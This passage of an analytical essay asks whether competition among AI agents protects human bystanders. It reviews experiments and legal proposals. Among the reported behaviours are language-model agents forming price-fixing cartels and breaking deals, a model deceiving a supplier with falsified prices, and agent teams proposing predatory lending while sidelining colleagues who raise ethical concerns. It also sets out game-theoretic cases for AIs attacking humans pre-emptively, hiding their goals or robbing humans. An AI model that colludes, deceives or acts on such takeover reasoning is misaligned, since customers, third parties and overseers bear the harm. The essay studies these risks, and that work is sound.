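Adding a third agent raised the rate of war for every model, partly because there was one more agent that could start a war. But each agent was also more likely to attack. In two-agent games, 79 of 160 agents attacked (49%), compared with 149 of 240 (62%) in three-agent games. In about half of the three-agent wars, all three attacked at once.

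Chupilkin's result counts against the idea that more rivals make agents more cautious, but it doesn't test the balance of power. Because the first attack ends the game, the third agent never gets a chance to side with the victim. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expected extra rivals to deter an attacker because it would have to defeat them all. In Chupilkin's game, an attacker gets the best outcome as long as the others are peaceful, however many there are.

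Agents fought less when they could exchange messages, but most of the improvement can't have come from anything they said to each other. An agent could read the other's messages only from the second round on, and 33 of the 34 wars in games with messages began in the first. Perhaps the prospect of talking made the models more cooperative. Games in which both agents attacked fell from 27 to 7 with messages, but betrayals, in which one agent attacked a peaceful partner, went from 25 to 27. Chupilkin didn't try messages with three agents.

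This game has no bystanders and no land or water for the players to take. Its results can suggest how readily models fight each other, but not how that fighting would affect people nearby.

### Sharing a lake

Simulations of shared resources come closer to the squeeze scenario. The best known is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues released in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes its rules. A pool, such as a lake of fish, holds up to 100 units, and the simulation runs for at most 12 rounds. In each round, every agent decides how much to take, and whatever is left then doubles, up to 100 units. If the pool drops below 5 units, it collapses.

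Five agents can each take 10 units every round, because the remaining 50 double back to 100. If each tries to take 12, the pool falls to 80 after one round and 40 after two, and they empty it in the third.

GovSim let the agents discuss their harvests between rounds. Even so, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models kept the resource going, mostly because the others failed to think through the long-term consequences. The models were from 2024, and better ones might avoid that kind of failure.

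Avoiding collapse wouldn't necessarily help anyone outside the group. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists GovSim's five measures: how long the resource survives, how often it survives, the total harvest, how unequally the agents share it, and how often they take too much. None measures how outsiders fare. A group that takes exactly 50 units every round scores very well, but it takes everything the lake can replace. If a village also took the 10 units it needed each round, the total would be 60 and the lake would be empty in the third round. The agents can keep taking 50 units only if the villagers take none.

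Newer experiments change the resource or the rules. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues gave four agents a shared store of electricity that refills fastest when it is neither full nor nearly empty. The agents could save energy of their own, add to the store, cut their consumption or draw on the store at night. The researchers told each agent to keep its own electricity running. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken. Each run used four copies of one model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3.

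All three models preserved the store when combined demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, all three overdrew the store, and within five to seven rounds its average level had dropped below the point at which it refilled fastest. The agents then had to rely increasingly on backup energy, and the store lost capacity.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that selfish but patient agents would have preserved the store, even without an agreement. The models behaved as though they cared much less about later rounds than patient agents would, although their instructions were to keep going. So rivalry alone can't explain the damage. More foresight would probably have prevented it, at least in this setting, where the agents that drained the store were also the only ones that needed it. A household that relied on the same store would have suffered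 too, but the experiment didn't include one.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents make their own rules for a fishery. After choosing their catch, they discuss laws, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can fine an agent, move fish from one to another or expel a member. In the harshest version, the fishery can't support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them.

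That restraint is encouraging and fits Ostrom's findings on people who make their own rules. But the agents could only have expelled voting members, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have voted on a law that kept the fishery going by shutting out someone without a vote.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* includes inequality by giving one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. The weaker agents can still respond by changing how they harvest, which a bystander who doesn't harvest could not do.

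### Prices that nobody agreed on

In pricing experiments, the agents' decisions affect customers, who are outside the contest. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales, and kept notes for later periods. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't suggest collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

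Fish and colleagues ran the market 42 times for 300 periods each, using two versions of the instructions. One version repeated the importance of profit, and the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The version that stressed profit led to higher prices, with combined profits close to those of a monopoly.

Their demand formula lets us calculate what this costs customers. The last column below shows customers' gain from trade, which is what their purchases are worth to them minus what they pay.

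| | Price | Units sold per period | Firms' combined profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | $1.47 | 94 | $44.6 | $71.5 |
| Monopoly price | $1.92 | 73 | $67.5 | $32.7 |

At the monopoly price, customers lose about $39 per period, more than half of what they would gain under competition. The firms gain about $23, less than customers lose, because some people who would have bought at the lower price buy nothing.

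The agents' notes suggest why prices stayed high. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues tested whether such notes affected behaviour by rewinding the simulation, replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and running it again. The agent then set higher prices. The main results also held with different kinds of agents in the same market, and with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

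This is good evidence that two AI rivals can fail to compete even when nobody tells them to cooperate, and that this hurts outsiders. But the same behaviour can also help people. Fish and colleagues similarly found that AI buyers in auctions held their bids down, and in the town with one power station, households gained when the agents stopped bidding against each other. So a tendency to avoid price wars would hurt humans who buy from AIs and help humans who bid against them.

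*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tests four AI agents in several games where two of them can secretly work together against the other two. In one game, players collect apples, clean a river so that more apples grow, and can freeze an adjacent player for five steps. The colluders avoid freezing each other. Most of the damage in this game came from holding the victims back rather than from extra apples for the colluders. The experiment measures harm to the excluded players, which few other experiments do, but those players are AI agents that can still collect apples and fight back.

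### A year of selling drinks

The pricing agents made one decision per period, while the agents in Vending-Bench Arena run a business. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has several models operate vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. The models order stock, set prices, deal with suppliers and customers, and can email one another.

Competing AI agents have often formed cartels. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed one to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 business simulation runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have formed more cartels because it interacted much more with its rivals in general.

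Cartels also broke down. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices once it was clear they would share a busy street. Each drink cost them $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, waited for the others to agree and then charged $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). Its customers paid a cent less than the agreed minimum, though a real price war could have saved them much more.

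A model's tendency to collude can change from one version to the next. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5 joined or proposed cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times in its own tests and rejected it every time. Neither of the two models it competed against colluded.

However, all three of those newer models deceived their suppliers. In a run with no competitors, Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old one had charged these lower prices. Competition may make such deception worse, but evidently models can deceive without it.

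Andon Labs tested the three models alone and against each other, which gives a rough idea of how adding competitors affects their earnings.

| Average money at the end of the year | Alone | Against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Each model made less when it had rivals, but together the three made $26,554, more than twice what one model made alone on average. The three machines therefore probably weren't dividing a fixed pool of money, unless the solo and competitive tests differ in some other way. In the commons game, by contrast, going from one contender to three reduces combined earnings by a quarter. Vending customers may have gained from the extra choice or lost through higher prices. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores a model only on its final bank balance, which doesn't distinguish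 money earned by stocking better drinks from money kept by refusing refunds.

### Training models to win

All these experiments used models that were already trained. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. A model wrote competing sales pitches, election messages or social media posts, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write like the winning text.

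Another model checked the results for falsehoods and other harms. These rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to remain truthful. Most started from low rates, so the relative increases sound more alarming than the absolute ones. With one training method, false claims in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. With the same method, misleading sales pitches from Llama rose by 14%, from 2.3% to 2.6%. In the one exception, false claims in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

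Training sometimes made a model behave worse with hardly any gain in success. With the other training method, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose by more than half, from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its pitches beat those of the untrained model only 50.08% of the time. El and Zou describe the models as gaining success by behaving worse, but here the falsehoods may have been a side effect of training, since they can't have done much to attract customers.

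The experiment is better evidence about selection than about rivalry. Training always compared two messages from the same model, so the experiment can't show whether ten competitors would lie more than two. But it complicates Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding. The audience chose which messages the model learned from, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed, and in most cases the model produced more falsehoods, though nobody had asked for them. El and Zou measured how often messages were misleading, but not how much harm they did to people who believed them.

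### More agents without any rivalry

Outsiders can also do worse when agents cooperate. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a 2026 study by Shen, Zhu and colleagues on Anthropic's alignment blog, compared single agents with teams that shared one goal. In ten tasks, the agents advised a business whose most profitable option would harm people, and in two they wrote software. The teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics in all 12 tasks.

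In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers because it recognised this as predatory lending. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. A team of copies of the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

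The teams divided up the work, and agents with narrow jobs often lost sight of the overall problem. Some ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, so it isn't an inevitable result of teamwork.

The borrowers in this task are outsiders who take no part in the discussion and can't respond to it. But they aren't simulated either, and the ethics score rates the proposal, not what happens to them. The study also makes it harder to attribute harm to third parties to competition. If ten competing agents treat people worse than one agent does, the cause could be competition or just the number of agents.

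### What would a direct test look like?

None of these experiments varies the number of competing agents while measuring what a passive party keeps. A direct test could adapt the shared-lake experiment by having a simulated reservoir supply both AI agents and a household that can't bargain, vote or retaliate. The researchers would vary the number of agents and record the largest share any one agent takes and the amount left for the household. If rivalry protects people, the household's amount should hold steady or rise as agents join. If rivalry only limits each agent, the largest share should fall, but so should the household's amount.

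The table shows what percentage of the reservoir would be left for the household if the agents behaved in each of three ways from the earlier discussion of the commons. The figures are illustrations rather than experimental results.

| Agents | Each follows its own interest | Each stops when taking more isn't worth the trouble (*c* = 0.6) | Each takes 10% of what it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
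| 3 | 25% | 70% | 73% |
| 5 | 17% | 67% | 59% |
| 20 | 5% | 62% | 12% |

The last two columns would differ clearly in a test with twenty agents but barely in a test with three. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* uses teams of three and five, but *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that larger groups are practical.

Chupilkin told agents that attacking a peaceful rival was the best outcome, and Fish and colleagues told theirs to maximise profit, so neither experiment can show how much an agent would take if its instructions didn't supply a motive. A direct test could give each agent an ordinary job, such as running a laundry that needs 2 units of water a day. Any water it took beyond that would be a measure of mild power-seeking.

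If each new agent brought its own laundry, total water use would rise even if no agent took too much. One version of the test should therefore divide a fixed amount of laundry among all the agents, however many there are. Another should keep the number of agents the same but give them a shared goal, as Shen and colleagues did, to separate the effects of rivalry and numbers. Some groups should consist of copies of one model and others of different models, since copies may share tendencies.

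The agents would also need a way to restrain one another, which Chupilkin's game didn't give them. They could report a rival, fine it or vote to cut off its supply. Researchers could then see whether the agents punish only a rival that grows too large, or also one that takes the household's water. Another version could add an outside monitor, like the one in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which reads the messages between AI sellers and scores them for signs of collusion.

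The game should be long, and the agents shouldn't know when it will end, because knowing the end was enough to start a war in every one of Chupilkin's games. In some runs, a real person should play the household and be paid according to how much water is left. The researchers could then let that person sell the agents something or move to another reservoir, and see how much difference it makes to be a supplier instead of a bystander.

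Even a clear result might not hold for the next model. Opus 5 joined or proposed a cartel in every arena game it played, and Opus 5.5 never did, so researchers would have to repeat the test with each new model.

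## Can law, or AI agents of their own, protect humans?

The household in that proposed test shares a reservoir with AI agents and has no way to resist them. Outside a laboratory, a law might give the household water rights that every agent had to respect, or the household might have a capable AI agent of its own.

### Living on what you own

Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want a safe, prosperous one, and wouldn't choose it by how its people answered a survey about values. If they were retiring there, they wouldn't even need marketable skills, as long as the locals respected their property. Hanson, an economist, thinks humans will be like those retirees once AIs are vastly more capable, because they will have little to sell but can live on what they own.

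The plan depends on AIs using the same law among themselves as they use with humans. AIs need property rules to avoid fighting one another. If the same rules cover human property, an AI can't weaken them without putting its own property at risk. In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson recommends strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, because our successors would hesitate to break them if they feared that the rest of contract law would break down too.

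Something similar may already protect the old. Younger people could take the wealth of everyone over 80, few of whom still work or could fight back. Societies don't do this, perhaps partly because if a state robbed one group, the others would wonder whether they were next. AIs might reason the same way, especially if they expected newer models to make them obsolete in turn.

The one reason Hanson allows for caring what your neighbours want is that they may crowd things you like, such as hiking trails. He expects this to matter much less than peace and productivity. But if instrumental convergence holds, AIs will want land and energy, and the crowding could matter a great deal.

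Suppose a retired couple has a pension of $30,000 a year and spends $10,000 on rent and energy and $20,000 on everything else. AIs cut the price of everything else by 90%, but their bidding quadruples rent and energy prices. The couple's old way of life now costs $42,000 a year. They can't afford it, even though every AI has obeyed the law and the pension has arrived on time.

### Why would AIs keep to the law?

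If AIs were strong enough together, they could agree to rob humans and still respect one another's property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, explains why this might be difficult even if none of them cared about humans. It treats law as a commitment by nearly everyone to side with the victim whenever one group tries to dominate another. An AI that wants to break the commitment has to recruit allies who hold most of the power, and any AI it approaches may report it. Even if the robbers succeeded, they would belong to a smaller group that had already robbed its weakest members once, and any of them could be robbed next.

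Suppose each AI owns 60 units and would gain 10 by joining the robbery. If joining creates a 20% chance that the others will later take everything the AI has, it can expect to end up with 56 units, so it should refuse. If the chance is 5%, it can expect 66.5, so it should join.

Because a shared law protects AIs as well as humans, it gives each AI a reason to care what its rivals take from humans, which a simple balance of power does not.

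An AI has more to fear from a robbery of humans if it resembles the victims. If the law treats humans and AIs as separate classes, AIs can rob the humans without worrying that they will be next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore recommends blurring the distinction, with one set of laws for everybody, many kinds of AI, mixtures of human and machine, and plenty of trade and friendship between the groups. The number of powerful AIs also matters, because three that together match everyone else's power could organise a robbery more easily than millions could.

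The post also argues that the comparison with people over 80 is poor evidence that law protects the weak, because most people wouldn't want to rob the elderly even if they could get away with it. Criminals and hated minorities are a better test, because fewer people would mind robbing them. The post offers a guess, without systematic evidence, that law still protects such groups a good deal, but it notes that people can easily steal from a minority under the guise of justice.

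AIs may also need general rules less than people do. According to the abstract of a 2024 Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, people value law partly because they can process only limited information, favour some people over others and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value it. If AIs could settle every dispute by a separate deal, they could protect one another's property without rules that also covered humans.

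### Trading instead of fighting

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *Virginia Law Review*) proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can, in order to prevent a war between AIs and humans. Under present law an AI is its owner's property, and a company will want to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first, and humans who foresee that have a reason to attack sooner. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters.

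| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because the winner of a war could ignore or destroy the court. A law against deleting AIs might help a little. If it let owners keep an AI working for them but forbade the worst treatment, an obedient AI might get a payoff of 1,500 instead of 0, and humans might get 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than fight, and humans would rather exploit it than leave it alone. But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would still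 need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, which would leave humans with less than 2,999. Humans would then prefer to leave the AI alone, and its best response would be to attack.

Salib and Goldstein's remedy is a long series of small trades. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce that bargain because the court would still exist if either side broke it. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and a war ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have won by a surprise attack. They also cite evidence about people, including that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today.

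Salib and Goldstein's calculation treats a trade in the distant future as equal to one today. They suggest that dropping this assumption would generally just require more trades. But sometimes no number would be enough. For example, if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. The outcome then depends on how often the two sides trade. An AI that values next year at 95% of this year would need about 86 trades a year to prefer peace, which doesn't seem like many.

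But if every trade carries a 0.1% risk that a rival AI will start a war and end trade for good, peace is again worth only 3,000 on average, and the AI should attack first. More AIs would mean more risk unless they restrained one another. Salib and Goldstein don't model interactions among AIs, since they treat all AIs as one player. They think this may be realistic at first, because copies of the first highly capable AI could act together and its success could discourage investment in others.

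Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, supports similar rights because they would give AIs less reason to deceive people. Barnett imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If it can't own anything and its owner would retrain it for having such a goal, it has to hide the goal or escape. If it can own property, it can buy or make paperclips openly, and it has something to lose by stealing. Barnett would still keep some controls on AIs.

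A commenter objects that AIs will look for ways around the law wherever lawmakers draw the line. An AI that wants to make paperclips can make more if it owns property, but it might make even more if it also secretly starts a profitable pandemic. Barnett answers that people with very different aims mostly live together in peace, and that good rules would give most AIs no strong reason to harm anyone. The commenter thinks people obey rules largely because they badly want to fit in, and AIs may not want that. Barnett's case is strongest for AIs of roughly human ability, because they would often get caught breaking the law.

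### What the rights would leave lawful

Property rights for AIs could make a war less likely but a squeeze easier. Barnett's honest paperclip maker is more troubling as a source of a squeeze than a criminal one. It would buy steel, land and electricity, and so would its competitors. Salib and Goldstein describe contracts as a way for AIs to obtain computing power one unit at a time instead of seizing it all at once. That is far better than a war, but ten contenders could buy up a valley the same way.

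Ordinary property law protects people who own something. It does little for a tenant, or for a household that has always drunk from a reservoir but has no right to the water. Courts may compensate someone whose well a neighbour has poisoned, but not normally someone who was outbid at an auction. Lawmakers could extend protection to some of the people who own nothing, for instance by giving each household a legal share of the reservoir, but a household that sold its share in a bad year would lose that protection.

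Giving AIs rights would also make it possible to restrict them in new ways. Salib and Goldstein point out that no penalty can deter an AI that owns nothing and expects to be deleted, because it has nothing to lose. Once the AI has property and a future, a fine can deter it. They say law could then punish self-empowerment, among other things.

Unlike rivalry, a law could limit the total that AIs take. For example, it could let contenders hold at most 300 of the valley's 1,000 hectares between them, and make them buy permits from one another to expand. Ten contenders could then hold an average of 30 hectares each, and a hundred could hold 3 each, but the farmers would keep at least 700 hectares either way. The limit would also give contenders a reason to inform on each other, because any hectare one of them held illegally would count against what the rest could hold.

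### Who enforces the law when humans can't?

Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs so strong that they "may simply not need anything from humans". They expect less powerful AIs to predominate for some time and argue that comparative advantage could keep human work valuable even to very capable AIs.

Mohseni replies that legal rights keep an AI trading with humans only while trade is worth more to it than breaking the rules, and that the gains from this trade disappear as AIs stop depending on humans. If each trade in Salib and Goldstein's example were worth 0.003 to the AI instead of 3, the AI would need almost 1.7 million trades to gain as much as it would from a successful attack.

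A law might outlast human leverage, but somebody would have to enforce it. Mohseni sees two possibilities. Another AI could enforce the law, in which case humans would depend on how much that AI cares about them. Or AIs could have a built-in constraint that makes them obey, which is a form of alignment. Either way, even with good laws, humans would still need AIs with suitable goals.

If the argument about precedent is right, an AI that doesn't care about humans might also enforce the law, because it wants protection from other AIs. That works only if several AIs have comparable power, since one that could defeat all the others wouldn't need protection. A commenter on Hanson's post similarly argues that a fair law must include effective ways to prevent centralised power, and might be possible if AIs were numerous and competed with one another. This may be the best argument for rivalry, because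 rivals that don't protect humans directly may still preserve a law that does.

But self-interested AIs would preserve only the parts of the law that serve them. They all have a reason to keep theft illegal. The 300-hectare limit, however, restricts all of them, so although each would report a rival that broke it, they would all benefit from abolishing it. Abolishing it wouldn't set a precedent for theft, so the fear of having their own property taken next wouldn't stop them.

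Human lawmakers might themselves abolish laws that protect humans. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. As machines replace people, that reason to serve human interests disappears. States that get little of their revenue from taxing citizens tend to be less accountable to them, and Mohseni sees the same mechanism there. For example, a government that gets nine-tenths of its revenue from data centres might have to decide who may use a reservoir in a drought. Households could still vote, but the government could lose most of its budget if it sided with them.

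### An AI agent for every person

If people can't rely on the law, they might do better with AI agents that bargain for them in the competition for resources. A farmer's agent could watch land prices all night, and a tenant's agent could find out what every neighbour pays.

The clearest gain for humans from having their own AI agent is speed. In the earlier example of bargaining with two much faster AIs, humans made the last offer about one time in 200. With an agent as fast as the others, they would make it a third of the time.

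The agent also has to be nearly as good as its rivals, and as in the contest described earlier, the more rivals there are, the smaller the gap must be. An agent whose costs are 5% above its rivals' can compete against 20 of them, but against 21 it does best to stay out. If people can afford only last year's model, their agent might therefore be right to advise them not to compete.

Loyalty is harder to check. Companies may train an agent to earn its client's approval, which isn't the same as serving the client. Mohseni works out what happens when an AI cares about a measurable stand-in for human well-being. Let α be the weight it gives to the stand-in, and ψ how faithfully the stand-in tracks the real thing, from 0 to 1. The AI then bargains as though the weight it gave to human well-being itself were

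αψ / (1 − α + αψ).

An agent with an α of 0.9 looks devoted, but its effective weight is about 0.82 if ψ is 0.5 and about 0.47 if ψ is 0.1. A client who sees only friendly reports and high satisfaction scores couldn't tell these agents apart.

The agents on opposite sides may also be copies of one model. A landlord's copy and a tenant's copy could bargain hard, or they could both default to the same figure for a normal rent. AI bidders have already held their bids down together without being told to, so it seems unwise to assume that two copies will compete just because their clients do.

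### Having something to withhold

Even a very capable AI agent needs something to bargain with. Mohseni proves that if AIs can buy an input they need from any of several identical groups of people, each group ends up no better off than without a deal, however much the AIs need the input.

Suppose an AI would lose 100 units a year if nobody maintained its power lines. Two towns can do the work, and either could earn 5 units doing something else. If only one town could do it, that town could charge nearly 100. Because there are two, they undercut each other until the price is close to 5. If both towns hired better agents, the price would probably just fall to that level sooner.

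The towns could get much more by bargaining together, and agents might help most with this. Large groups find it hard to agree on a price and harder to catch members who undercut it, but their agents could do both with little effort. In this case, language models' tendency to avoid price wars would help people who sell to AIs, but only as long as AIs couldn't do the work themselves.

People who control a chokepoint, meaning something that AIs need and can't get elsewhere, have the most to withhold. Advanced chips and the factories that make them are examples, and some proposals for governing AI rely on controlling these. Mohseni agrees that such control gives humans leverage, but the leverage belongs to whoever has the control. In a worked example, a small group that controls what AIs depend on stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AIs are almost independent, even if the AIs don't care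 about the group at all. Everyone else falls below the baseline much earlier unless the AIs care about them. The average across all people can be above the baseline while most people are below it.

The majority's fate then depends on how the small group treats them. Mohseni calls this "the alignment question, asked of people". The question arises even if AIs never have goals of their own and always obey, because the majority is then bargaining with whoever gives the AIs orders.

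Personal agents would run on those same chips. If a tenant's agent runs on a computer that the landlord's company owns, the company can slow the agent down, read it or switch it off. So broad access would require not only a low price but also the ability to move an agent to another provider, and providers that are independent of the companies people bargain with.

### The people who still have no agent

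Even loyal agents don't necessarily make the competition less harsh. Salib and Goldstein note that if rival groups of people each had an AI that served only their narrow interests, the AIs would be in conflict too. In the commons game, a new contender leaves less for everybody outside the contest, whoever it works for.

In this example, nine company agents share a reservoir with a town of 100 households. Some households get agents that compete on equal terms with the company agents, and the other households share equally whatever water these agents leave. The game gives these results.

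| Households with an agent | Each of them gets | The nine companies get | Left for other households | Each household without an agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90% | 10% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 45% | 5.0% | 0.06% |
| 50 | 1.7% | 15% | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 90 | 1.0% | 9% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 8% | 0.9% | – |

The first ten households to get agents receive 50 times what they had before. The other 90 lose almost half of the little they had, partly to their neighbours. Households without an agent are worst off when about half the town has one, and then their situation improves because fewer people have to share what is left. When everyone has an agent, the households together get 91% of the water instead of 10%. Broad access would therefore help the town, but if agents spread slowly from rich households to poor ones, the poorest would first become worse off.

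People outside the town wouldn't benefit. The households would escape the squeeze by joining the contenders, but together they would nearly empty the reservoir. If a village downstream relied on whatever water they left, its supply would fall from 10% to 0.9%.

The town could instead use one agent for all 100 households. That agent would be one of ten contenders, so it would take 9%, and 9% would be left. Even if the households got both shares, they would have far less than the 91% that separate agents would win. In the power lines case, by contrast, people did better by bargaining as one. Agents should combine when the people they represent have something to sell, but when anyone can take the resource, each household gains by sending its own agent, and the village loses.

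If the law limited all contenders together to half the reservoir, they would compete for shares of that half, and a new agent would reduce the other contenders' shares but not the village's half. The town's agents could help enforce the limit by checking meters, challenging permits and reporting companies that took too much. But they would be working for the town, so if its households wanted more water than the limit allowed, loyal agents would help them argue for raising it.
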